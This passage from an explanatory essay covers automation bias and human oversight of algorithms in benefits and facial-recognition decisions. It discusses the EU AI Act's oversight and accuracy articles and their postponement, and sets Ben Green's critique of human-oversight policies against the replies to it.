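These results come from code and may not carry over to benefit claims. They suggest that the second AI, like a person, should judge the file before it receives the first one's conclusion. Even then, the two programs may make the same mistakes, and their agreement can mislead people more than a single program would, as it did the quiz teams in *AI, Take the Wheel*. The office should measure how often both are wrong on the same file before it lets the second replace a person.

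### What the EU AI Act requires

Several of these measures will become legal duties in the European Union. The AI Act sets rules for "high-risk" systems, which include many that public authorities use to grant or withdraw benefits and many that identify people by their faces. Three articles bear directly on reliance:

- **Article 13** requires providers to give the organisations that use a system instructions that state its accuracy, the measures behind that figure and the foreseeable circumstances that could change it. Where appropriate, they must also state how well it performs for particular groups.
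- **Article 14** requires providers to design systems so that people can oversee them effectively. Overseers must be able to understand a system's limits, disregard or reverse its output and stay aware of automation bias, which the article mentions by name.
- **Article 15** requires an appropriate level of accuracy throughout a system's life, and requires the provider to declare that level in the instructions.

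These duties do not apply yet. They were due to start in August 2026 for uses such as benefits and biometrics, but an amending law, the Digital Omnibus, postponed them when it entered into force on 27 July 2026. They now start on 2 December 2027 for those uses and on 2 August 2028 for AI in products that other EU safety laws cover (National Law Review, *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force*, 2026).

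The Act would give the benefits office better information than a slogan, but perhaps not the number it needs most, which is how many of its flags will be wrong. None of the three articles sets a minimum percentage or requires a provider to state that number. The provider can't know it without the office's base rate, so the office still has to calculate it or run a local test.

Training people about automation bias is a weak safeguard on its own, since it did not reduce omission errors in Skitka's experiments.

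Article 14 is stricter about systems that identify people remotely by their faces or other physical features. An organisation may not act on a match unless at least two competent people have separately verified it. EU or national lawmakers can waive this requirement for police, migration, border and asylum authorities if they consider it disproportionate, so it may not apply where a false match does the most damage.

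Reviewers need to work separately because a second person who knows the first one's answer may go along with it. Even two independent reviewers can be wrong if both only compare the faces, as the security contractor did in Robert Williams's case. Checking where the suspect was at the time of the crime would be more useful than having a third person compare the faces.

### Does human oversight excuse bad systems?

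Ben Green argues that policies calling for people to oversee government algorithms can do harm. He examined 41 such policies in *The Flaws of Policies Requiring Human Oversight of Government Algorithms* (2022). In his view, the evidence suggests that people can't reliably do what these policies require, such as noticing which outputs are wrong, so the policies make flawed systems look acceptable. An agency can adopt a dubious algorithm because a person has the final say, then blame that person when something goes wrong.

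Green would first require the agency to justify using an algorithm at all and to show evidence that its proposed form of oversight works. The public would then review these justifications, and the agency could go ahead only with democratic approval.

The first step of his argument has a lot of support, since people in the experiments above often failed to pick out a machine's errors and most of the remedies helped only a little. The second step is harder to test, because we can't observe which systems governments would have rejected without a promise of human review. The Home Office's response to the NPL's findings on face searches is consistent with the second step, since the department pointed to the people who check every match.

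One reply is that oversight fails mostly because institutions give reviewers too little time, no feedback and no real power, all of which can change. Article 26 of the Act partly addresses this by requiring organisations to assign oversight to people with the necessary competence, training, authority and support. Green could accept this argument and still ask for evidence that better-run oversight works. Planted errors and random audits would provide some, which is a good reason to require them.

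Another reply is that people do more than correct errors. *Humans in the Loop* (2023), by Rebecca Crootof, Margot Kaminski and Nicholson Price, lists other roles, such as slowing a process down, giving reasons and treating the people affected with dignity. A claimant may reasonably want a person to hear her case even if that person is no more accurate than the software. But an agency that keeps a caseworker for this purpose should say so, and not present the caseworker as a guarantee against mistakes.

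A third reply is that removing human review may make decisions worse. In Michigan, fraud findings that involved people were wrong about half as often as those that the software made alone. The gap may exist because people and software handled different kinds of cases, but it is still a reason to keep human review until something better is in place. Green's proposal avoids this problem only if agencies that fail his test stop using the algorithm instead of just removing the human reviewer.

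Both sides focus on the official. In *The Illusion of Opting in AI-Mediated Consequential Decisions*, Ji (2026) objects that debates about oversight usually neglect the person affected by a decision, and asks whether that person can understand and challenge it. This matters practically as well as morally, because the person affected may know that the machine is wrong. The sub-postmasters knew that Horizon's shortfalls were false long before any court did, and an honest claimant knows where she worked last month. The benefits office could tell her why the software flagged her claim and give her two weeks to send her payslips before it stops the payment. This would mean paying some fraudulent claimants for two weeks longer. Some honest claimants would also miss the letter, as people did in Michigan, so the office should phone those who don't reply rather than treat their silence as fraud.
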